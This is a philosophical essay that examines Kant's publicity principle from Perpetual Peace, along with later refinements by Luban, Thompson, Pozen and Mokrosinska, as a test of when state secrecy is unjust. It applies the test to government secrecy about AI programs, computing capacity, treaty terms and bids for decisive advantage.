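# Kant's Publicity Principle as a Test of Secret AI Strategies

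## Kant's principle and the kinds of AI secrecy it is asked to judge

The publicity principle is a test for injustice in politics. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed it in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short book on how states might end war permanently. "All actions relating to the right of other men," he writes, "are unjust if their maxim is not consistent with publicity." A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, stating what the person does and for what end. Roughly, a plan that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing its maxim to everyone would wreck the plan because everyone would oppose it. Applying the test only requires imagining the announcement.

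Governments and companies that build advanced AI want to keep many things secret, from the layout of a data center to the purpose of a whole program. Kant's publicity principle is one way to judge when this secrecy wrongs someone.

Translators differ over the wording. In *Republicity*, Zöller (2024) quotes a version that calls the actions "wrong" and the maxim "incompatible with publicity". The choice matters little as long as "unjust" keeps the legal sense Kant gives it.

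### Where the formula stands in *Perpetual Peace*

Kant wrote the book in the form of a peace treaty. Six preliminary articles list things states must stop doing, such as signing a peace while secretly keeping a grievance for the next war. Three definitive articles describe the lasting arrangements: republican government, a federation of free states, and hospitality toward foreigners. Two supplements and two appendices follow, and the formula appears in the second appendix, which is about how morality and politics can agree.

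Kant's first appendix, *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, explains why anyone would want such a formula. It contrasts the moral politician, who chooses political principles consistent with morality, with the political moralist, who shapes a morality to suit the statesman's advantage. Kant says that political moralists follow a few maxims they do not divulge: seize what you can and find the excuse afterward, deny that anything was your fault, and set your opponents against one another. The formula is plainly meant for these people, because it tests maxims by whether they need to be concealed.

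Kant also grants, however, that these maxims no longer fool anyone, since everybody knows them, and that great powers feel ashamed only when the maxims fail. If politicians can keep using well-known tricks, then public knowledge of a maxim does not always defeat it. Presumably they still hide which trick they are using on whom. Much of the later argument about the test concerns this difference between a general rule and a particular use of it.

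### Right, and why it has to be public

Kant's term "right" is broader than the English word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that it covers law, justice and individual rights, and concerns only outward conduct that affects other people. In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant calls an action right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Neither the motive for an action nor its success affects whether it is right. When a merchant buys goods, for example, the purchase is right if both sides dealt freely, whether or not he makes a profit. A right in the strict sense also includes an authorization to use force against anyone who violates it, because such force only counters an obstacle to freedom.

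Public right is Kant's name for the body of law that must be publicly known in order to secure each person or state its due. His argument for publicity starts from people living without a state. However well disposed they are, each does what seems right to him, and no judge has the authority to settle a quarrel between two of them over a field. Nor does anyone have to keep off a neighbor's property without a guarantee that the neighbor will do the same, and such a guarantee can work only if the neighbor knows about it. People in this condition therefore have a duty to leave it and live under common laws, which must be public.

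The content of the law barely changes in the move. People owe one another the same duties as before, but according to Zöller they gain permanence, because claims that held only provisionally now hold reliably when everyone recognizes them and a state backs them. Kant gives the example of a horse sold at a market. The buyer cannot trace the horse back through every previous owner, because the inquiry would never end. If the buyer has followed the public rules of sale, a court treats the horse as the buyer's, and an earlier owner with a better title must make a claim against the seller. The rule works only if buyers, sellers and judges all know it.

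In the second appendix, Kant argues that if we take away from public law everything that depends on circumstances, the form of publicity remains, because justice "can only be conceived as publicly known" and nobody holds a right except through justice. Every legal claim must therefore be *capable* of publicity. The principle behind a state's actions must be able to survive publication, but the state need not publish everything it does.

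Kant divides public right into three branches: law within a state, law between states, and a law of world citizenship. AI secrecy falls mostly under the first two, since a government can hide a project from its own citizens, other states, or both. The difference matters because states have no common legislature or judge, and Kant thinks law between them presupposes some kind of federation.

### Four claims Kant makes for the principle

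Kant calls the formula "transcendental", meaning in part that it is a priori, so reason can arrive at it without first observing how people behave. A note in Jonathan Bennett's modernized version, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), explains that we accept such a principle because justice would be impossible without it, not because we derive it from premises we already hold. Zöller writes that Kant excluded morality from transcendental philosophy in the *Critique of Pure Reason* because morality always has to reckon with desire and inclination, which we know only from experience. By 1795, Zöller adds, Kant was willing to use the term for the theory of right, though still not for ethics.

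Applying Kant's test does not require an opinion poll, because he says the opposition an unjust maxim would meet is necessary, universal and foreseeable a priori. He also says this opposition is due *only* to the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone. The word "only" matters because people can also oppose a plan out of greed or confusion, which shows nothing about whether the plan is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) fairly criticizes Kant for never explaining the link between a plan's defeating itself and its being unjust. Instead, he compares the principle to an axiom, certain but impossible to prove.

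Kant also claims that the principle is juridical as well as ethical. For him, ethics concerns virtue and the motives people act from, while a juridical principle concerns what people may demand of one another. A leader who hides a plan purely out of concern for humanity therefore gets no credit for that motive. The plan's purpose still matters, because nobody can tell whether disclosure would defeat a plan without knowing what it is for, but the result doesn't depend on whether the purpose is noble or base. For example, if a government conceals chips in order to exceed a limit it has agreed to, that is its maxim, and the result is the same whether it acted from fear or ambition.

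The principle is also only negative. An action is unjust if its maxim fails the test, but it may still be unjust if the maxim passes. Kant's reason is that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. A conqueror whom nobody can resist, for example, could announce his invasion in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore reads publicity as a necessary but not sufficient condition of rightness. By contrast, it treats the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme rule of morality, as both necessary and sufficient. That rule tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law. Zöller pairs the negative formula with an affirmative one, about maxims that need publicity in order to succeed. He finds that together they give a necessary and sufficient condition for politics to agree with right, though as an overall assurance and not a guarantee in each case.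 Kant's remark about superior power counts against treating the negative formula as sufficient on its own.

Last, Kant says the principle is easy to apply, because one can recognize a false claim of right at once by "an experiment of pure reason". This claim has held up less well than his others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the answer can depend on how broadly one words the maxim, and Kant gives no rule for wording it. The same secret can pass the test under a general description and fail it under a detailed one.

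### Two other Kantian ideas about openness

Kant's publicity principle is easily confused with his defense of free discussion. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant argues that a people needs only one freedom to enlighten itself, the freedom to make public use of its reason. A person uses reason publicly when writing as a scholar for the reading public, and privately when acting in a civic post. As Zhao (2025) notes in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, these labels reverse ordinary English usage, since a soldier carrying out orders counts as private and someone writing a book at home counts as public. Kant says that an officer must obey orders on duty but may point out the military's mistakes in print. Likewise, a citizen must pay a tax but may publish objections to it.

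This is a liberty to speak and needs real readers, whereas the publicity principle restricts how people act and its audience can be imaginary. Kant also uses a different test for laws in the essay, asking whether a people could impose such a law on itself. He uses it to reject a church council's oath to hold one doctrine unaltered forever, even though the council could have sworn that oath publicly. Zöller nevertheless counts the essay as part of the principle's prehistory, because Kant already treated publicity there as essential to a commonwealth.

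Kant added a "secret article" to the 1796 reprint of *Perpetual Peace*. He admits at the start that a secret article in public law is, as far as its content goes, a contradiction, but he supplies one anyway, which requires states armed for war to consult the opinions of philosophers on how public peace is possible. Rulers would find it humiliating to ask their own subjects for lessons, so instead of openly asking, the state lets philosophers talk freely and publicly about war and peace, and listens. Kant wants rulers to listen because he thinks that holding power corrupts a person's judgment.

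Scholars disagree about how much of this is a joke. Zhao reports that one reader took the article as a joke, while others found a serious defense of free speech beneath the irony. Zhao thinks the article begins a longer transition in which the freedom to speak spreads from philosophers to all citizens, and rulers eventually carry out what the public has concluded.

This secret, which Kant himself published, hides only that rulers listen to philosophers. Disclosure would make the rulers look somewhat less dignified, but the arrangement threatens nobody's rights, so Kant's formula does not condemn it, even though it seems to conflict with his rejection of secret reservations in peace treaties at the start of the same book. He brings the three ideas together near the end of the second appendix, where he remarks that philosophers would soon expose a secretive politics by publishing its maxims,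 if rulers dared to let them.

### The AI secrets in question

Little published work applies Kant's formula to AI strategy, so most of what one can say about AI has to be worked out from Kant's text and from philosophers' discussions of the formula as applied to rebellion, police operations and freedom-of-information law. Discussing the AI cases also requires three terms. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Computing capacity is the stock of AI chips and data centers available to train and run AI systems. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work.

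A classified AI program is a state project to build, test or use AI whose existence, purpose or results are legally secret. States usually cite foreign rivals as the reason for the secrecy, but it also keeps information from their own citizens, who pay for the program and may be subject to what it produces. Depending on the program, citizens may know that it exists but not what it does, or they may not know that it exists at all.

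Hidden computing capacity is a stock of chips or data centers that a state or company conceals or understates. Capacity limits how large a model the owner can train and how many copies they can run at once, so outsiders who know the figure can estimate what the owner is able to do. Concealment makes that estimate unreliable, and where states have agreed to a cap, it may also be cheating. Kant similarly observed that other states see a growing war chest as a threat, and would attack first if its size were not so hard to learn.

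Secret terms between states are provisions of an AI agreement that the parties keep from their own publics or from other states. Two allies might secretly promise to share model weights, or publish a limit on military AI and secretly agree to exempt one system. These terms differ from the tacit reservation in Kant's first preliminary article, where one party to the treaty may be hiding its intentions from another.

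An undisclosed bid for decisive advantage is a concealed attempt to gain a lead in AI large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals and keep them from catching up. People usually imagine achieving this through superintelligence. The bidder has a motive to hide the plan, since rivals who learned of it could speed up their own work, join forces or attack first. This case looks closest to what Kant had in mind, a project that would unite everyone else against it. His remark about superior power also poses a problem here, because a bidder who is already far enough ahead can safely announce the plan.

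## How the publicity test works, step by step

Kant sets out his test in a single paragraph without dividing it into stages, but applying it takes four steps. The person applying it first states the maxim, then imagines announcing it to everyone concerned. Third, they ask whether the announcement would defeat the maxim's purpose. Fourth, they ask whether it would do so because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice. People tend to forget this last step, where most of the problems with the test begin.

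### The four steps

Stating the maxim means writing it down as a rule one is prepared to follow. The rule includes the purpose of the plan, but not the private feeling behind it. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) describes maxims more loosely, as the agent's motivations or subjective principles. The narrower reading is safer because many politicians do just things out of vanity and would rather not admit it, so a test that included their motives could reject just plans.

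The second step does not specify whether announcing a maxim means only that everyone knows it, or also that everyone knows that everyone else knows it. The difference matters when only a coalition could stop the plan. Five small countries might each learn that a large neighbor plans to annex them, yet each might hesitate to propose an alliance if it thought the other four did not know. Kant's prediction that such states would unite seems to require the stronger kind of publicity. The announcement also has to come before the action, because a conqueror loses nothing by explaining his plan after he has carried it out.

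Novak notes that the test can be run in private because the announcement is only imagined. The official who wants to carry out the plan will usually run it, and he has strong reason to judge the plan leniently. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), therefore moves from the imagined announcement toward a real one. He argues that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that their policies will face it.

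Luban also condenses the test into a question officials can ask themselves: could I still get away with this if people knew what I was doing and why? The question is handy but covers only the first three steps. The same is true of a version in Kant's preparatory notes, in which a maxim conflicts with public law if announcing it would make it impossible to act on.

The published version is more demanding because the plan must be defeated because everyone would oppose it, and Kant holds that only injustice could cause such opposition. He infers the injustice from the universal opposition, so his inference doesn't apply if only some people would oppose the plan.

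The test also can't show that a plan is unjust if publicity would make it fail without anyone opposing it. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gives an example in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought some lies could be justified as long as lying stayed rare. But if people generally recognized lying as legitimate, their distaste for it would fade and lies would multiply. Publishing Sidgwick's maxim would defeat it because people would copy it.

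### Rebellion

Kant's first case is whether a people may overthrow a tyrant. He answers no, though he concedes that the tyrant has injured the people's rights and that deposing him does him no injustice. Kant still thinks that subjects act illegitimately in the highest degree when they seek their rights this way, and that if they lose, they can't complain of injustice when the tyrant punishes them severely.

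The maxim is roughly "we will use force against our ruler if he becomes a tyrant". Kant asks whether the people would dare to publish this intention while agreeing on a constitution at the founding of their state. Doing so would defeat their purpose, which is to establish a state. By reserving a right to use force against the ruler, they would be claiming lawful power over him. He would then not be the supreme authority, and without a supreme authority there is no state. Kant concludes that rebellion is illegitimate and that its maxim would have to be kept secret.

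Rebels want to remove a tyrant, but the purpose that fails in Kant's argument is founding a state, which may have happened centuries earlier. The fourth step is also missing. The plan fails because two clauses of an imaginary constitution contradict each other, not because anyone opposes it, so there is no universal opposition from which to infer an injustice. The person most certain to oppose a real rebellion is the tyrant, and Kant has just said that deposing him does him no wrong.

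The third step is also questionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it assumes that a ruler is no ruler if the people may ever use force against him, and that no state can exist without such a ruler. Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, traces the problem to Kant's habit of treating the head of state and the constitution as the same thing. If they were the same, deposing the head of state would abolish the constitution, and no constitution can contain a law permitting its own abolition. Wit objects that a king's death would then be a revolution.

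Kant's second argument is that if anyone could coerce the ruler, someone would have to stand above him, someone else above that person, and so on without end. Wit finds this "rather desperate", because it works only if an endless chain is a contradiction. He thinks Kant confuses physical power with authority. The argument against rebellion protects the constitution and gives no special immunity to the person who holds office.

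Modern law gives Wit some support. Since 1968 the German constitution has granted all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right is public and can apply to people in office, yet the German state has survived. A Kantian could correctly answer that the clause only defends the constitution, but many people who rebel against tyrants say they are doing the same.

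Kant also applies the test to the ruler. The ruler can openly declare that he will put the ringleaders of any rebellion to death, even if they believe that he broke the basic law first, because his power is irresistible and he loses nothing by declaring this. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this result comes purely from power relations and doesn't imply that a rational public would approve. Kant doesn't say what follows if the ruler is weaker. If a shaky government's threat of executions would bring more people into the streets, its maxim would defeat itself, even though a strong government could declare the same maxim safely.

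### The large state and its small neighbor

In the last of Kant's international cases, a small state divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous territory to survive. Kant asks whether the larger state may annex the smaller. Its maxim is to absorb small neighbors whose land it needs, and the audience is other states. If they heard of it, Kant says, the smaller ones would unite early or other powers would "dispute the prey", making the plan impracticable. He takes this as a sign that the maxim is illegitimate, and adds that the injustice can be very great even though the victim is small.

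This case suits the four steps much better than rebellion does, because the purpose stays the same throughout and there are real opponents with something to lose. However, the third step now depends on a forecast of how other states would react. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a large state may know that nobody will intervene, as in situations like Cuba and Chechnya. Publicity would then not hinder the large state, and the Encyclopedia says that by Kant's logic the annexation could in principle be fair. This is slightly unfair to Kant, who says explicitly that passing the test proves nothing. It is still awkward that the annexation fails the test only if the neighbors are watchful, since the small state loses the same thing either way.

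The fourth step shows that some of the opposition in Kant's own example arises for the wrong reason. The small states unite to defend their independence, since any of them could be next. The other powers could block the annexation just as effectively, but they want the territory for themselves and would happily commit the same injustice. Neither group amounts to "everyone". The maxim arguably threatens every state that might someday have a stronger neighbor, but the strongest power on the continent has little reason to worry about that.

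Kant has a partial defense. He says the test is easy to apply between states only if they have already joined in a compact to preserve peace. Zilber (2016) agrees in *„Zum Geständnisse zu bringen“* that the international examples are hardly convincing in a state of nature. The argument is stronger inside a league, because the members have committed to securing one another's freedom. Each of them then has a rightful complaint about the annexation, whoever the victim is.

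### Putting a number on the frustration

Kant writes as if publicity either defeats a plan or doesn't, but usually it just makes the plan harder. The following measure is a reconstruction and isn't in Kant. Let the self-frustration of a plan, *F*, be its chance of success if the maxim stays secret minus its chance of success if the maxim is published:

*F* = P(success if secret) − P(success if published)

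To use invented numbers, suppose the large state in the annexation example has an 80% chance of succeeding if it keeps its maxim secret and a 15% chance if it announces it. Then *F* is 0.80 − 0.15, or 0.65, so most of the plan's chance of success depends on secrecy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the standard counterexample, in which the police plan a special operation against the local mafia on a particular day. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide. If the raid has a 90% chance of success in secret and a 5% chance once the date is out, its *F* is 0.85, so by this measure it is more self-frustrating than the annexation. But it isn't more unjust, and the Encyclopedia adds that even ideal and rational observers would have no reason to think it unjust at all. A large drop in the chance of success shows only that a plan needs secrecy.

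We then have to ask what causes the drop. Suppose that in the annexation case, the alliance of threatened small states accounts for 45 of the 65 percentage points, and the greedy rivals account for the other 20. In the police case, all 85 points come from criminals avoiding arrest. Only the 45 points are evidence of injustice. A forecast of the plan's success could not identify them, because that requires judging whether the opponents have good grounds for resisting.

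A small *F* isn't reassuring either. *F* can't exceed the plan's chance of success in secret, so a plot that is unlikely to succeed scores low however vicious it is. A massacre with a 10% chance of success in secret and a 2% chance if announced has an *F* of only 0.08. A surprise restaurant inspection would score much higher. Plans backed by overwhelming power also score low, because they succeed whether or not they are announced.

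The reconstruction also departs from Kant because all these chances depend on facts about who the opponents are and what they can do, whereas Kant says that we can run the test by reason, without consulting experience.

### Who the public is

The Kant scholar K. R. Davis resolves this by taking Kant's public to be an ideal one, made up of imagined people who are rational and disinterested and consider the general interest. Zilber, drawing on Davis, describes them as abstract world citizens who care above all about the right of humanity. Kant's general argument needs such a public because no actual public opposes injustice as reliably as he assumes. Most interpreters, Zilber reports, agree in one way or another that you can't rely on either the people or the elite to resist injustice. Actual people often put their own community's interests ahead of humanity's and easily approve of unjust populist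 slogans.

Zilber also cites the Kant scholar Blesenkemper, who observes that in a totalitarian state any political maxim can survive being made public, and some unjust ones even require it. For example, a government can't impose racial segregation without telling people about it. Blesenkemper concludes that whoever runs the test has to imagine being in the position of every other person, presumably including the people the law is meant to keep out.

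Kant's examples, however, depend on opponents who act, such as small states that form alliances and rival powers that send in troops. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the idea of frustrating a purpose no longer applies once we switch to an ideal public, because Kant's ideal public apparently judges maxims impartially but does not act against them.

That may be slightly hasty. The philosopher Adrian Piper has argued that even a community of perfectly enlightened utilitarians would have trouble coordinating if its members all knew that promises held only when the calculation favored keeping them. So ideal people could upset one another's plans if we let them act as well as judge. But Kant's small states unite because they are frightened, not because they are ideally rational and impartial.

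In practice, the formula contains two tests. We can ask whether impartial people would accept the maxim, or whether actual people would stop the plan if they knew about it. The answers often differ. The mafia would ruin the police raid if they knew about it, even though impartial people would accept it. The actual public might support the persecution of a hated minority, which impartial people would reject.

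The ideal version of the test gives better answers, but publicity has little effect on them, because impartial judges would reject an unjust maxim just as firmly if they were told of it privately. In the version with an actual public, publicity does affect the answers, but they are often wrong.

There is still a case for considering how actual publics would react. *The Publicity Principle* connects Kant's thinking to what it calls the Enlightenment's article of faith, that ordinary citizens can reflect on political affairs without guidance. Plato, by contrast, thought that governments need noble lies. If ordinary people's judgment is even roughly sound, the fact that they would oppose a plan is some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence probably varies from place to place. Zilber quotes the philosopher Gerhardt's view that people become more sensitive to the contradiction in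 unlawful aims as binding law develops within and between states. On that view, opposition in a country with working courts and a free press would count for more than opposition, or silence, in a dictatorship.

### When the wrong people object

A defender of Kant has a fairly good answer to the police raid case. The mafia would oppose the raid, but most of the town would be glad of it, so the opposition isn't universal and Kant's inference doesn't apply. (Leaving the date out of the maxim would also help, though Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be.) But if the test requires universal opposition, it no longer rules out annexation in Kant's example either, because the opponents there are only some small states and a few greedy large ones.

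The answer is also less useful when the hostile people are the majority. In the 1950s, Alabama tried to force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list. The US Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP in 1958, noting that members whose names had been revealed in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Disclosure could have crippled the organization in Alabama, and much of the white public would have helped cripple it. That hostility doesn't show that the NAACP was doing something unjust, because its opponents were the ones acting unjustly.

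This example is weaker against Kant than it looks, because the NAACP's maxim was public all along. The organization campaigned openly against segregation and openly refused to name its members. It kept only the membership list secret, because publishing it would have been unsafe. *Making the Ideal Real* (2016), an article on publicity in Kant's moral philosophy, finds in Kant a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that it is sometimes permissible to sidestep the moral law in the face of evil. The article disagrees and maintains that publicity is how we can deal with evil in a non-ideal world. Even this strict duty applies to principles, so presumably it doesn't require anyone to give members' names to people who might attack them.

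In a more damaging example, the maxim itself provokes the attack. Eberl and Niesen, whose commentary on *Perpetual Peace* Zilber discusses, point out that an empirical test seems to class a maxim as unjust whenever interested groups can be expected to unite against it. For example, if a state surrounded by monarchies announced that it intended to become a democracy, the neighboring kings might join forces to prevent it. Leaving out dates or names would not help, because the kings object to the principle. The plan fails the third step because of the same principle that makes it just.

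Eberl and Niesen think treaty relations offer a solution. The maxim would have to survive publication as a rule for *any* state, so the alarm of a few particular kings would no longer decide whether it passes. Zilber doubts this. He says that each step toward generality moves the test further from actual reactions and back into a thought experiment, and that the difficult problem of vetoes among actual states remains.

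### Luban's repair

Luban suggests a more direct remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls sound. Frustration counts as a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally defensible grounds. If people would turn against a doctrine merely because it is complicated or because they prefer something less demanding, their reaction is hardly relevant to whether the doctrine is just.

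The police raid then stops being a problem, because a mafioso's wish to avoid arrest isn't a defensible ground for frustrating it. The opposition of employers who would have fired NAACP members doesn't count either. The annexation still fails the test, because the small states are defending their independence. It fails even though the other powers would oppose it out of greed, since Luban requires defensible grounds only "in part".

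The repaired test also identifies less obvious wrongs. Luban imagines courts that really aim at peace and stability but let the public believe they aim at justice, because people accept decisions more readily when they think them just. If the courts admitted this, people would become less willing to accept their rulings, and with good reason. Someone who takes a dispute to court gives up the chance to settle it by other means, believing that the judge is trying to decide who is right.

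Kant's verdict that rebellion is always wrong holds up less well. His argument relies on a contradiction in an imagined constitution and involves no opposition whose grounds we could examine. In an actual rebellion, the tyrant has no defensible ground for resisting, because Kant concedes that deposing a tyrant does him no injustice. Other subjects might object that they would lose the protection of law during the fighting. That ground is defensible, and weighty in some rebellions, but it falls well short of showing that every rebellion is wrong.

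An obvious objection to Luban's repair is that it assumes what the test was supposed to find out. To decide whether the small states have defensible grounds, we need to know whether they have a right to independence. If they do, we already know that annexing one of them is unjust, and imagining an announcement adds nothing. The problem is worse in the case of the democratic state among monarchies. A republican will say that the kings have no defensible ground for stopping their neighbor's reforms, while a believer in hereditary rule will say that they are protecting lawful thrones against a dangerous example. Both can apply the repaired test faithfully and keep the opinions they started with.

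This difficulty comes from Kant, not Luban. In his fourth step, Kant attributes the opposition to injustice, so the test always included a judgment about injustice. He obscured that judgment by asserting that universal opposition could have no other cause. Once we admit other causes, someone has to decide whether the opposition in a given case is due to injustice.

The best reply is to use the test only as a warning sign, which doesn't need a theory of justice to make officials examine something they might otherwise have skipped. An official who finds that his plan depends on secrecy has to list the people who would stop it if they knew, and then say what is wrong with their reasons. He can often do this without settling what justice is in general. People with very different political philosophies can still agree that a burglar has no claim to advance notice of his arrest, and that a small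 country has a claim not to be invaded.

This reply works, but it weakens Kant's test. He promised a criterion that would immediately expose a false claim of right, and the test now gives only a reason to investigate. It is most useful when the planners haven't thought about the objectors at all, which is fairly common in secret work because the objectors aren't present. When both sides already know each other's reasons and disagree about whether those reasons are good, the test is least useful.

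## Which security secrets pass the test

Every government has to keep some secrets, such as where it stores weapons, who its informants are and how its codes work, and most people think it is entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant never suggests his publicity test rules out all secret actions. The test applies to maxims, so an army can announce "we hide our ammunition depots from anyone who might attack them" and go on hiding the depots, because the announcement gives an attacker no useful information.

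The trouble is that an official with something ugly to hide can usually find a respectable principle to announce as well.

### Publishing the rule and keeping the secret

Citizens of a democracy are supposed to judge their government's policies, but judging some policies requires a discussion that would reveal and so defeat them. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) takes this dilemma from the political theorist Dennis Thompson and uses it to examine how governments protect their intelligence sources.

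Thompson's solution is second-order publicity, in which the government publishes and defends the rule permitting a secret but keeps the secret itself. Drug testing in sport works this way. Athletes know that testers may turn up on any day without warning, and they can argue against that rule before they agree to compete, but nobody tells them the date. Luban's repair of Kant's test explains why this is fair. It counts only objections with morally defensible grounds, and the athlete who most wants to know the date has none, because he is cheating.

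*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), an article on American government secrets, divides the arrangement into three stages. First, people decide what kinds of information officials may withhold. The United States, for example, publishes its rules for classifying documents in an executive order. Officials then withhold the information, and the public may not know whether it would approve. Later the secret comes out, and people can judge how the officials used their permission.

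The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that citizens can authorize something they know nothing about, because political authority doesn't depend on the content of each decision. A tax binds people who think the rate is wrong, as long as the legislature set it properly and within its powers. She reasons that if a decision can bind citizens who disagree with it, it can also bind citizens who don't know its details. But they do have to know and accept the rules under which officials decide.

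Her argument depends heavily on those rules. She says secret policies have authority only if they stay within limits citizens have set and someone can hold the officials to account. Citizens can't tell whether a secret policy stays within those limits, so someone else has to check.

One of her cases shows how this can work. A Belgrade organization asked the Serbian intelligence agency for information, and the country's Information Commissioner ordered the agency to hand it over. The agency refused, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the organization, partly because the agency had defied the order. Serbian law let the agency keep secrets, but it also let the Commissioner, an outside official, order disclosure when the agency withheld too much.

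*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* notes that Thompson also requires the secrecy to be necessary, so publishing a rule is not enough for him. A published rule classifying a ministry's lunch menus would fail his test because the menus don't need to be secret.

### Neither confirming nor denying

Freedom-of-information laws usually require an agency to give a reason when it refuses to release a record, but sometimes the reason reveals the secret. Suppose a gang leader asks the police for their file on payments to a particular member of his gang. If the police reply that they have the file but can't release it, he learns that the member is a paid informant.

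American agencies answer such requests with the "Glomar" reply, neither confirming nor denying that a record exists. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

The reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a record exists for 10% of the people whom requesters ask about, and the agency always gives the Glomar reply for them. Let *q* be the share of the other 90% for whom it gives the same reply. Someone who receives it can then work out the chance that a record exists:

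P(record, given the reply) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × *q*)

If the agency uses the reply for only a tenth of the people without records, the chance that a record exists is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%, so the requester learns a lot from the reply. If it uses the reply for everyone, the chance stays at 10%. The agency therefore loses nothing by announcing a uniform policy, but it would be hurt if people noticed that it makes exceptions.

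The Stanford Encyclopedia states the Glomar rule roughly as follows: if an agency may legitimately refuse to release a document, and giving the reason or admitting that the document exists would defeat the refusal, the agency may withhold both the reason and whether the document exists. According to the Encyclopedia, a government can openly acknowledge this rule if the public has discussed the list of legitimate reasons and there are procedural checks. The Encyclopedia contrasts the rule with Sidgwick's proposal that utilitarians should hide even their belief that secrecy can make an action right. A government that publishes a Glomar rule admits that it sometimes acts on grounds it won't disclose.

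A defensible Glomar rule can still conceal a wrong, so an agency can avow the Glomar reply only when it could also avow the kind of activity the reply conceals. Poland's government, for example, refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had secret prisons on its territory. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), also by Mokrosinska and published on the Blog of the APA, reports that Polish leaders saw the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and thought security required them to help keep the secret. Their maxim was something like "we let an ally hold prisoners in secret on our soil, and refuse to say so, in order to keep the ally's protection". The prisoners would have had very good reason to object to it.

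### How broadly to word the maxim

The result in the Polish case depends on how one words the maxim. A government could publish "Do what national security requires" and offend almost nobody, but "Hide the prison from the people who might close it" would have caused an outcry. Following Luban, the Stanford Encyclopedia says that the more specific a maxim is, the greater the risk that publishing it will defeat it. Requiring very specific maxims would rule out harmless secrets, such as the date of the police raid on the mafia, while accepting very general ones would allow nearly everything.

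This objection is serious because the device that lets the Glomar reply pass the test also lets through policies that ought to fail. Luban's courts, which secretly aim at peace rather than justice, fail the test, but the Encyclopedia shows that a more general version of their maxim passes. The courts could announce that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever this best serves the real goal. That sounds like an abstract remark about administration, but it permits the same deception.

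"Do what national security requires" also has a defect of its own. In her 2026 essay, Mokrosinska considers the view that governments must respect democratic principles unless a threat is grave enough to override them. She replies that each unforeseen threat gives officials a reason to lower the threshold again, until the principle no longer restrains them. Britain's freedom-of-information law, for instance, let ministers veto disclosure in "exceptional circumstances", and they used the veto to withhold Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner warned that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release such minutes, requests for Cabinet minutes would always count as exceptional.

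Chinen finds a similar looseness in the claim that disclosure would endanger intelligence "sources and methods". This is sometimes true. The Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor would have lost their information if Japan had found out. But many methods are already public, and some are hard to evade even when known. Protecting a source is also only as valuable as the intelligence it provides, which can be modest. An official who only cites "sources and methods" hasn't shown that disclosing the secret in question would put valuable intelligence at risk.

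One fix is to require that every maxim be stated with its end, its means and the people whose rights it affects. Kant doesn't require this, but it follows his text fairly closely. A maxim already includes a means and an end, and nobody can tell whether a plan affects other people's rights without knowing who those people are.

The requirement deals with several difficult cases. "Do what national security requires" can't be tested yet because it specifies no means and no people. The courts would have to say "we promote peace by letting people who bring us disputes believe we are trying to do them justice", and those people would object. The police can say "we arrest suspects by surprise so they can't escape" without mentioning a date, because the date is neither the end nor the means.

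An official can still describe the means vaguely. Pozen discusses the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans expected their government to test new weapons and keep the details secret, but not to experiment on people in this way. An official who said "We test the effects of new weapons in secret" would name a means but omit the crucial detail that the tests were done on people.

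So the requirement needs a further rule that the maxim include any fact that would give the people it affects a new and defensible reason to object. The words "on human subjects" would have to be included under this rule, but the laboratory's street address normally would not. People will still disagree about which reasons are defensible, but they will at least be arguing about a particular fact, such as whether the subjects consented, rather than about the meaning of "national security". It would also help if someone other than the official worded the maxim, ideally a lawyer for the people affected.

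Pozen proposes a version that Congress could write into law. The law would require the executive to publish the types of activity it undertakes, its reasons, and the procedures and legal authority it relies on, but not the content of particular operations. He borrows a distinction from Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who would allow "particular secrets" about identifiable sources and targets but forbid "general secrets" about larger plans and goals. Pozen admits that the two kinds can be hard to distinguish.

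### Secrets nobody knows to ask about

Sometimes even a general description would surprise people, because they have no idea that the government is doing anything of the kind. In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called such a secret "deep." If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her but doesn't know what was said, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to pry. The secret is deep if she has no idea the meeting took place, and then it can't occur to her to look for it.

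Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they find out. In his example, a few CIA officers plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret becomes less deep if they tell lawyers at the Justice Department, even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers have a different job and may try to stop the plan. Telling everyone the day after the killing would barely reduce the secret's depth, since nobody could then influence the decision.

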